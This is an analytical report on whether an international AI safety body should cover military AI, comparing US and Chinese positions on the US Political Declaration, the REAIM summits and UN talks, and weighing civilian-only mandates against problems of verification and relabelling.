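# Should an International AI Safety Body Cover Military AI? US and Chinese Positions and the Case for a Civilian-Only Mandate

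## What the dispute is about and how to judge it

An international AI safety body is a treaty organisation that would assess, set rules for or inspect the development of artificial intelligence (AI) across countries. In mid-2023 academics, companies and public figures, among them the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, began to call for one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The IAEA's inspectors check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. States founding a similar body for AI would have to settle in its mandate, the founding text that sets its subjects and powers, whether it may look at military work.

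In its weakest form, such a body would only make assessments, with experts collecting evidence on what AI systems can do and reporting it to governments. A stronger body would also set standards, such as the safety tests a developer must run before releasing a system. An even stronger one would inspect states and companies to check whether they follow the rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys literature that includes proposals for all three. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an organisation that would certify whole countries and leave firms to national regulators. Other countries could then ban imports of goods that depend on AI from uncertified places.

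Whether the body covers armed forces matters little for scientific assessment but a great deal for inspection. A panel of scientists can learn much of what it needs from published work. Inspectors cannot if they have to enforce an upper limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, the rule that Finke (2026) takes as a working assumption in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. They would need to know about every large training run, including any in a defence ministry's data centre.

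Most of these proposals aim at catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Possible causes include an AI-aided biological attack, a large cyberattack or an AI system that escapes its operators. The European Union's voluntary code of practice directs AI developers to assess four dangers by default, which Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) list in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Armed forces took an interest in several of these long before AI companies did. Finke's list of risks that governments might want to reduce also includes military AI and a failure of mutual deterrence, the fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking one another.

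Military AI means any AI that armed forces develop, buy or use, not just weapons. When the UN Secretary-General asked governments in 2025 where they saw opportunities for it, their answers included surveillance, support for commanders, cyber defence, peacekeeping, logistics and training. Much of this work resembles what large companies do, often with the same software. So if the mandate didn't mention military AI, member states would still have to argue about it once inspectors reached a data centre with a defence customer.

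Governments have so far mostly chosen to leave armed forces out of general AI governance. Bruun and colleagues describe a "clear separation" between military and civilian AI inside the UN, whose new scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance deal only with non-military AI. Defence exemptions also recur in national laws across the twenty jurisdictions covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

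### Three ways to draw the line

"Civilian only" can mean quite different things, even when applied to a single product. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task. It sells the model to a hospital, whose doctors use it to help with diagnoses, and to a defence ministry, which adapts it for battlefield triage, the sorting of the wounded by urgency. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) gives almost exactly this conversion as an example of why such models are dual-use, meaning usable for both civilian and military ends. The conversion takes little effort because the model's abilities are already general.

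The simplest way to define a civilian-only mandate is by user. The mandate would cover anything a hospital does with a model but nothing a defence ministry does with it, not even running payroll or a clinic for soldiers' families. The rule is easy to understand, but it assumes that states agree on what counts as the military. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that some states give their armed forces policing, border control or disaster relief duties, while others confine them to the battlefield. The same border-surveillance system could therefore be inside the mandate in one country and outside it in another.

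A variant of this line depends on who built the AI instead of who bought it. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as everything except AI "built under the direct authority of the state" for its armed forces, intelligence agencies or similarly sensitive work. The ministry's copy is civilian under that definition because a company built the model for general sale. Elsewhere they base the distinction on the context in which people use the technology, which would make the copy military. Either definition is adequate for separating two fields of policy, but an inspector at the ministry would need to know which one applies.

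The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers AI systems according to how they are used. In the text from the Council of the EU, Article 2(3) exempts systems on sale or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation is involved. Under *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage, a company that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must meet the law's requirements, as the developer in the example would have to. The ministry may use the system for military purposes without meeting those requirements, and so may a private contractor that runs the triage software for the army. If the ministry then lends the software to a relief agency after an earthquake, the relief work falls under the law, and whoever is using the software there must make sure it complies.

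If rules cover AI models according to their capability, it doesn't matter who uses them. When a hospital and a defence ministry use the same model, the rules cover both copies or neither, at least until the ministry modifies its own. Lawmakers can't measure dangerous capability directly, so they use a proxy. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act defines a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and regulators presume that a model belongs to it if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

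The EU's rule does not depend on capability alone, because the Act binds only those who place such a model on the market. A model that a ministry trained for itself and never sold would not be covered, however much computing power went into it. Finke's limit applies to training itself, so it would cover that model. It would also apply before a developer had any customers to classify, since developers train a model first and find most of its buyers later.

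### The two claims

Those who want armed forces left out predict that states will join only a body that stays away from their militaries. They can point to recent evidence. In December 2025 the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI whose practical effect was three days of informal talks. Bruun and colleagues count 167 states in favor and five against. China did not vote against it, but in February 2026 both governments declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI. *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, from the European think tank ECDPM, describes both as unwilling to give up a technological advantage for the sake of precaution. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a reason. In national security one state's gain tends to look like another's loss, whereas rules for civilian AI may leave everyone better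 off.

Trager and colleagues propose regulating civilian AI first because private firms lead the field, politicians were already discussing civilian rules, and arms control is slow and often fails. They cite an estimate that in 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. They still consider military AI important and want governments to pursue rules for it in parallel. They also expect civilian rules to spread, since armies depend on civilian technology and would come under pressure to match its safety standards. The nuclear precedent gives this some support, since the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors and later grew far more intrusive.

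People on the defence side worry about the same spread. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) warns that military exemptions are porous at best when the technology is dual-use, so civilian regulation can hurt defence by shaping the market it buys from. A government that accepted this would have reason to distrust a civilian-only body too. The United States has also rejected the UN's Global Dialogue, which is non-military by design, arguing that centralised control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. There is therefore good evidence that Washington and Beijing resist outside rules on their militaries, but much thinner evidence, at least for Washington, that they would join a body whose mandate left their militaries alone.

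The opposing claim is that a body that cannot see military work would miss much of the danger it exists to prevent. Trager and colleagues grant a large part of this. They write that militaries control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, and that competition between militaries can be much more severe than competition between firms, which may push states to take significant risks. In *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen (2026) describe how AI could disrupt the network that controls nuclear weapons, or start a cyberattack on the military's behalf, and leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide what to make of the other government. A civilian-only mandate would cover neither case. Some experts in both countries evidently think the subject is negotiable, since an American and a Chinese author set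 out steps for their governments in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*.

Governments can also reverse their refusals. Finke argues that states accepted IAEA inspections, an unprecedented intrusion, because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at no less than one in three. Finke assumes that governments negotiating over AI would be comparably afraid of it. The argument depends mostly on that assumption, and the American votes of 2025 do not suggest that Washington shares the fear.

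How much a civilian-only body would miss depends largely on where armies get their AI. If they mostly buy the models that firms sell to everybody, rules on developers also shape the military copies, at least until delivery, and the body would miss less than its critics fear. It would miss a great deal if armies train their own models or rework the ones they buy. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes commercial models already passing into military use. This supports both sides, because civilian rules could reach the developer but not the changes a defense ministry makes after purchase.

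### Four tests

Four tests help to tell a workable civilian-only mandate from an empty one.

The first is coverage, meaning which dangerous activities fall inside the mandate. All three lines would cover a criminal who uses a commercial model to design a pathogen, but a line drawn by user or by use would exclude an army's cyber unit. Loss of control is harder to cover because it could begin in any sufficiently large training run, and only a line drawn by capability would include all of those.

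Relabelling is the possibility that work escapes the rules because somebody calls it military. A company that disliked a safety rule might move its next training run under a defence contract. The EU AI Act makes this harder for ordinary firms because it exempts only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so a sale to a hospital would bring the product back under the law. That wording does nothing about a state programme that never meant to sell its systems. The Act also covers law enforcement and public security, and Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, notes that public security is hard to tell from national security in practice. An interior ministry could therefore try to avoid the rules by classifying a surveillance system as national security.

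Verification depends on whether outsiders can tell civilian AI from military AI. Hickey calls this distinguishability and rates it low for the data and algorithms that go into a model. Computing power is the most promising thing to check, though the machines that run climate simulations can also run military ones. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes civilian and military projects sharing cloud services, models and researchers, and recommends that institutions separate them, which would give inspectors something to examine. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds no equivalent for AI capabilities.

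*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that the IAEA checks whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Under a military exemption, inspectors could still check correctness by visiting declared sites and comparing them with the paperwork. They could not check completeness, because an undeclared data centre may be a violation or an exempt military site, and the state need not say which. Written rules present the same problem, because governments often leave their defence regulations unpublished, and an outsider cannot tell an unpublished rule from a missing one.

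The last test is participation, meaning whether the United States and China would join. They are the two leading AI powers, and a body with only one of them would bind that one while its rival continued. Designs that do well on the other three tests often make participation less likely. A capability line covers the most and leaves the least room for relabelling, but it would bring inspectors closer to military secrets. Hickey, following the scholars Vaynman and Volpe, observes that when civilian and military users share a technology deeply, inspecting the civilian side is more likely to expose military weaknesses. Some designs go much further than inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, allows narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort against a state that builds the forbidden systems. The two governments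 also start from different positions. In 2025, Washington rejected the UN's Global Dialogue, while Beijing proposed its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

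## The US Political Declaration on military AI, which China did not join

Two years before it rejected the UN's dialogue, the United States asked other governments to endorse its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding list of good practices for armed forces. It launched the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first in a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit issued a separate outcome document. The United States published a revised, final version of the declaration that November.

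Vice-President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the US declaration (Steene and Jenks, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023). Steene and Jenks both advise the US military, and Steene helped develop the declaration. By 13 November the State Department had announced 45 partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* (Wang) noted China's absence. The Pentagon's news service reported a total of 47 the following week. The total was 54 when the endorsing states first met in March 2024 (Akin, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024).

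### What the ten measures ask of a state

The declaration applies to "military AI capabilities", which Steene and Jenks take to include everything from weapons to payroll and promotion systems. Its ten measures are lettered A to J.

Measure A calls on states to have their armed forces adopt the declaration's principles. Measure B calls for "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep military AI within international law, in particular international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). Steene and Jenks name training in the law of war and a system for reporting violations as other steps a state might take.

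Measure C calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications". These include weapons, but each state decides what else qualifies. The Pentagon already had such a procedure for autonomous weapons. Its Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review these weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them, with some exceptions.

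Under Measure D, states should minimise unintended bias. To explain why the measure covers only unintended bias, Steene and Jenks give the example of a promotion system that an army deliberately tilts towards soldiers with language skills. Measure E calls for "appropriate care" from the personnel involved. Under Measure G, people who use a system or approve its use should be trained to understand its limits and avoid automation bias, the tendency to simply defer to the system.

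The other four measures are closest to the work of an AI safety body. Under measure F, a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit how developers built a system and what data they used. Measure H calls for each system to have "explicit, well-defined uses", and measure I calls for rigorous testing within those uses throughout the system's life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, the state should check that its critical safety features still work. Measure J covers safeguards against failure, such as the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

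The February version was firmer about shutting systems off. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces a passage saying that states should build systems that operators can disengage or deactivate. The final November text gives shutting a system off as one example of a suitable response. The February version also called for states to discuss how the practices would apply to their exports of military AI. The November text omits this, along with a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

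None of the declaration's ten measures bans a weapon or limits what a state may build. Six of them use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each state judges for itself what is appropriate. The declaration ends with six undertakings, including to implement the measures and continue discussions. Only one resembles a reporting duty, a promise to "release appropriate information" about implementation, but it sets no timetable or format and names no recipient. The declaration has no provisions for inspections, penalties or withdrawal.

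### The American case for voluntary norms

The drafters meant the declaration to start a process. Steene and Jenks call it an important first step, "but still only a first step", toward stronger international norms. In the meantime, it was meant to cover all military AI without settling the definitions that treaty negotiators argue over. It says only that AI "may be understood" as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, and it treats autonomy as a spectrum.

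The administration also argued that military AI could make the world safer. In a November 2023 fact sheet, it said that faster and better information would help leaders avoid unintended escalation, and promised that the declaration would preserve each state's right to defend itself and to develop AI for its forces. Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, reports that Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's policy chief, described the endorsing states as a community for exchanging best practices. CNAS, a Washington think tank, conceded in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that the declaration was neither a treaty nor a detailed framework, but saw in it the beginnings of a consensus and noted that Libya and the Dominican Republic had signed alongside the usual allies.

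The participation figures support part of this case. Few arms agreements gather 54 states in thirteen months, and the March 2024 meeting drew 161 participants from 60 countries. They planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal to share the chairs with the United States. But endorsing the text required little of many states. Measure D comes from the Pentagon's own ethical principles and closely resembles a principle NATO had already adopted, so a NATO ally could endorse it without changing anything. Endorsers also had no duty to report, so their number is weak evidence that any army tested a system more carefully than before.

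### Why China stayed out

Wang cites analysts who saw China as more interested in multilateral discussion than in limits on its military options. The evidence is stronger for the interest in discussion than for the reluctance to accept limits. In October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. The US declaration was close to what the initiative objected to, because Washington drafted the text before opening it for endorsement, and other countries could only accept the wording or stay out.

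China endorsed the call to action on military AI from the Hague summit in February 2023, and in November it joined the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on the safety of advanced AI in general. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggested that the US declaration's authorship may have put off China and Russia more than its contents did. China's support for the Bletchley Declaration fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that Beijing found civilian AI safety easier to endorse than anything about its army. Proponents of a civilian-only mandate could cite the Bletchley signature, though it committed China to very little.

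Fear of limits is a weaker explanation, because the declaration contains none. Wording can still matter to China, which declined the 2024 summit document mainly because of a passage on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The final Political Declaration had no such passage, so that objection cannot explain China's refusal in 2023. The promise to release information may have deterred China slightly. China is secretive about its military AI, and *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) cites a Brookings assessment that outsiders cannot judge with high confidence how mature these systems are.

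Beijing's wider complaint is that the leaders in a technology write rules that preserve their lead. Xi's initiative opposed technological monopolies, a clear reference to the United States. As Grantland and colleagues recount, American export controls were forcing Chinese defence firms and agencies to use older chips while the Biden administration pursued decoupling from China. Beijing therefore had reason to distrust a code of conduct from Washington. The declaration's ten measures do favour countries with experience, since the United States already had a weapons review process and testing rules to build on, but they leave latecomers free to build whatever the leader builds. The complaint applies much more strongly to the chip controls than to the declaration.

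### The declaration under the second Trump administration

Just Security, an online forum on law and security, reports that the process stopped when the US administration that set up the working groups left office in 2025. The US did not need to renounce the declaration to end the process, because the declaration has no mechanism that runs without American effort.

Later decisions leave little doubt that the administration is unsympathetic to the project. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome" regulation, and set out to counter Chinese influence in governance bodies. In October, the United States voted in committee against the UN resolution on military AI, having supported the previous one, and warned of "a global governance regime" with control over American warfighters. That objection to the UN would not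 rule out a voluntary declaration written by Washington, but the administration has not gone back to one.

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, issued its AI strategy on 9 January 2026. It opens under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to Just Security, the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, above a call to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Under the strategy, AI would be used in battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, adds that officials are to find and remove bureaucratic barriers to the military's use of AI.

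Under the strategy, companies must also accept that the armed forces may put their models to "any lawful use", a requirement that led to a dispute with one supplier. Measure B of the Political Declaration also calls for lawful use, but the Declaration covers testing, training and the means to shut a system down as well. The new clause restricts what sellers may prohibit, but by itself it does not cancel the Pentagon's own checks, most of which are in Directive 3000.09.

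That directive dates from 2012, and the Biden administration last revised it in January 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons. Besides the senior reviews, the 2023 version requires developers to test hardware and software. It also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and preserves "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle.

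The order includes safeguards as well as deregulation. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary, lists duties to test AI systems for security and reliability and a ban on using them for unauthorised surveillance. An annual review could either tighten or loosen the rules. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the Pentagon to treat the software that runs a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring more of it under the directive.

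A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit the judgment of commanders and operators. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told Congress that the directive leaves "human judgment" undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite it at any time without a vote. A section of the defence act for 2026, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Pentagon to notify lawmakers when it waives the directive, and a Senate committee approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer.

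On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 7 January 2027 as the date for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. The command needs new legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act. The Political Declaration does not prevent this, since it concerns how states build and use military AI and does not limit the amount.

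### Whether it could be the military chapter of a safety body

A body that wanted to include armed forces without inspecting them might adopt the declaration as it stands. The declaration covers every kind of military AI, so member states would not have to argue over which defence systems count. It is much weaker on catastrophic risk. It has no measure on biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and the measures that bear on loss of control depend on the "well-defined uses" in measure H, which a general-purpose model does not have. An army could test such a model thoroughly for planning supply routes, satisfy measure I, and never find out whether the model would help a user design a pathogen.

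Relabelling civilian AI as military would remain attractive, because a defence contract would replace the body's binding civilian rules with ten voluntary practices. There would be almost no verification, since measure F, according to Steene and Jenks, gives nobody outside a state's own defence establishment the right to audit anything. China never endorsed the Declaration, and the United States no longer leads the group of states that did.

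A treaty could still draw on the declaration's measures. It might require each member to certify every year that its defence ministry had tested its largest models and could shut them down, without handing over the results. This would add the reporting duty that the declaration lacks and expose fewer secrets than an inspection. Inspectors could not check the certificates, but a false one would breach the treaty. China would probably want to renegotiate the wording in a forum it had helped to shape. The United States would have to accept a duty to an international body, which goes far beyond the UN talks it voted against in 2025, even if its own officials had written the practices.

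## The REAIM summits

The Hague summit where Washington launched its declaration was the first of three so far. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series and have hosted or co-hosted every summit. Before the first summit, governments had mostly discussed military AI in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The Dutch wanted to discuss other military uses of AI too, and to include companies and academics. About 2,000 people attended the Hague summit. The organisers have never invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

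Each summit ended with a document for states to endorse. None of these documents is legally binding or provides for inspection, so a state that endorsed one and later ignored it risked little beyond embarrassment. That makes the summits a low-stakes test of whether the United States and China will join anything that covers their armed forces.

### The three documents

The Call to Action, the outcome document of REAIM (2023), has 25 points. The first 16 mostly state what the endorsers recognise, for example that adopting AI too slowly may put an army at a disadvantage while adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm. The later points make mild requests, asking states to train people, share good practices and develop national frameworks for responsible military AI. Critics quoted in Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* objected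 that the text ignored AI-guided drones and the danger that an AI could escalate a conflict.

According to point 17, AI develops "primarily in the civil domain". The endorsers took this as a reason to involve companies, and advocates of a civilian-only safety body rely on the same fact.

The Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) is more specific. It names the uses that most need attention, including AI-enabled weapons, combat decision support and cyber operations. It states that humans remain accountable for what military AI does, and that the people who rely on its outputs should be able to understand and trace them. It also comes closest to addressing the dangers a safety body would exist to prevent. Point 5 stresses the need to stop AI from helping states or terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction and includes a clause on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions.

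Point 6 of the Blueprint calls for controls to keep harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors" without reducing fair access to AI in other fields. Such controls would need a way to distinguish harmful military AI from AI used in other fields, and the Blueprint offers none. The endorsers committed only to further discussion of testing protocols and national oversight. *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, argued that the document would achieve nothing unless countries spent money on carrying it out.

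Spain, the next host, wanted to turn the agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures". The resulting Pathways to Action, from REAIM (2026) in A Coruña, resembles a checklist for a defence ministry. Before deploying a system, the ministry should assess its risks and test it against defined uses. It should also keep audit trails, have a way to report incidents, review the legality of new weapons and name a responsible official, such as a chief responsible AI officer.

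The Pathways also encourages voluntary steps between states, such as sharing their methods of legal review and considering arrangements for communicating in a crisis. It suggests exploring visits to facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security". This is the closest the three documents come to verification, but a state could refuse every visit and still comply with the text.

The Pathways made progress on catastrophic risk by listing loss of control among the risks of military AI and warning that progress towards artificial general intelligence or superintelligence (AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities) may outpace the methods for checking that systems are safe. But it took a step back by including no passage on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A commission of experts set up after the first summit had recommended a binding agreement on human control of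 nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) found none of these in the Pathways. It calls the omission of the nuclear agreement unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals.

### Counting the endorsements

Published counts of endorsements for the 2023 Call to Action differ. The Dutch foreign minister said at the summit's close that more than 60 countries had endorsed it (Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*), and Reuters reported the same. A month later, Just Security counted 57 endorsers among the 80 states at the government meeting, and RSIS has since written of "more than 50". The official list, the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), includes territories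 as well as states, which may explain part of the gap.

The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives a figure of 61 states for the 2024 summit. Lee's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* reported that 96 states had sent government representatives.

The number of states endorsing the 2026 declaration rose after the summit. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported 35 endorsements from the 85 attending states on the closing day. RSIS counted 40 on 26 February. A later list, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine.

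| Summit | Document | States attending | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 80 | 57 (other reports: more than 50, more than 60) | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 96 | 61 | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 | 35 at the close, later 45 | Declined | Declined |

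Support relative to attendance fell from about 71 per cent to 64 and then to 53, even counting the late endorsements of 2026. These shares are rough, because a state can endorse a document without having attended. Besides the two powers, India also held back. It attended the first two summits but endorsed neither document, and it is not on the Spanish list.

### China's reasons

In 2023 China endorsed the Call to Action while recommending that states work through the UN. After the Seoul summit, China's embassy there did not immediately comment, according to Fortune (2024). Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reports that Ma Shengkun, who led the delegation, urged the major powers to respect each other's security concerns and avoid an arms race. It also reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, listed China's principles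 for governing AI. The newspaper accused foreign media of hyping China's refusal, but neither official's remarks explained it.

Outside observers have therefore had to guess at China's reasons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) connected the refusal to the Blueprint's nuclear clause and noted that the White House had already disclosed that China was unwilling to make that commitment. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) says only that China opted out "likely for strategic reasons". The nuclear clause could explain the 2024 refusal but not the one in 2026, when the text had no such clause.

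China's official account of the A Coruña summit gives no reason either. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, delegation head Li Chijiang called on countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", keep weapons under human control and support the UN's role. He also promised that China would stay out of an AI arms race and be transparent about its policies.

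Geopolitechs also summarises an article by Jin Liang of the Beijing Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, which does offer reasons. Jin argues that principles such as "responsible use" are vague and that the document does nothing to offset the lead of countries that started early, so it could entrench Western dominance. Jin adds that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs to stay free to develop and deploy it. These reasons are in tension, since a text too vague to bind anyone would hardly restrict China's development. Jin also says both powers saw little value in signing because the document lacked force.

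Officials and researchers close to the summits suggest a simpler explanation, that some states dislike detail. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR warned in Seoul that going "too fast, too soon" would put many countries off (Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*). Yasmin Afina, also of UNIDIR, told Waldersee in A Coruña that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. This fits China's record, since it endorsed the vaguest of the three summit documents and declined the two that went further. Three decisions are not much evidence, though, and China's relations with Washington and its allies changed over the same years.

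### The American reversal

The United States endorsed the first two documents under President Biden and declined to endorse the third under President Trump. The content of the Pathways does not explain the change well. Much of its guidance for defence ministries is already in the Political Declaration, which the United States had written, and its few additions, such as the facility visits, are voluntary.

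American officials have explained their opposition most clearly at the UN. When the General Assembly considered its resolution on military AI, the United States argued that letting the UN determine the future of AI would be a gross violation of national sovereignty, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The argument fits REAIM poorly, because REAIM is not a UN body and leaves each government to judge its own conduct. Just Security notes that Washington has not rejected the summits in the way it has rejected a UN role.

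Analysts and delegates offer political explanations instead. Several people at A Coruña told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions European alarm over a possible American annexation of Greenland, along with disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies. These tensions may explain why fewer allies signed quickly, but they do less to explain why Washington itself refused.

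In Jin's Chinese interpretation, the United States wants to protect its lead in military AI and prefers to write rules within its own alliances. The first claim matches the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which calls for military AI dominance. The second describes the Biden administration better than its successor, which has left the Political Declaration idle.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Waldersee that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone would gain from restraint but each fears being the only one to practise it. Jin uses the same comparison, and adds that the secrecy of military AI makes cheating hard to detect. The comparison fits a binding treaty better than it fits the Pathways, because a state gives up almost nothing by endorsing them. Endorsement might still cause political problems at home for a government that campaigns against AI regulation,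 since legislators and courts could cite the text against its armed forces.

### A fourth summit in Nairobi

The A Coruña summit took place months later than planned and ended with no successor announced. Three weeks later, RSIS doubted that states would agree to hold another. UNIDIR's director said REAIM was at an inflection point now that UN processes were growing (UNIDIR, 2026).

In June 2026 Kenya offered to host the fourth REAIM summit, which will take place in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027 (Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*). Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the summit would concentrate on putting responsible AI into practice, including through training and stronger institutions (Etyang (2026), in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*). Harjani advises Kenya against making another outcome document the main aim, and suggests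 working groups on particular problems and a permanent way for companies to take part. If Kenya follows this advice, there may be no new list of endorsers to compare with the earlier ones.

### Wrong subject or wrong forum

Supporters of a civilian-only mandate can make a strong argument from this record. REAIM asked for no inspections and imposed no penalties, yet it lost the support of both the United States and China as its documents became more concrete. A safety body with authority over military AI would need even more concrete rules and would seek to verify compliance. The two countries are unlikely to let foreign inspectors read their audit trails if they will not endorse a recommendation to keep them.

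The other reading is that REAIM was the wrong forum, and there is some evidence of this for China. According to Just Security, China voted for the UN resolution on military AI, attended the talks that followed in Geneva in June 2026 and supported a new UN process. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told the meeting that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, and set out China's proposals for governing it (Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026)). But there was no text at those talks for China to accept or refuse. Whatever it says in public, China will probably be cautious about anything that would constrain its current military advantages, according to Just Security. The forum also cannot have been decisive on its own, because China already preferred the UN in 2023 but still endorsed the Call to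 Action.

Moving the talks to the UN would make matters worse for the United States, which voted against the resolution and stayed away from Geneva. Direct talks with Beijing have gone somewhat better. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted this agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia in November 2026. Both leaders could evidently accept a principle about military AI in direct negotiations. But it is a single principle, similar to ones already in the REAIM documents, and one official's account of it is weak evidence that either government would accept an international body.

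The American reversal also makes the record a limited guide to the future. Washington's position changed with its government, and a treaty on AI safety could take longer to negotiate than one presidential term. The founders of a safety body could try to allow for such changes by requiring consensus in its military work. Just Security suggests that a UN process in which every outcome required consensus might attract the United States and Russia, because each could block whatever it disliked. A safety body with the same rule might also gain members, but any one of them could then stop it from ever examining a military programme.

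## China and the United States in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

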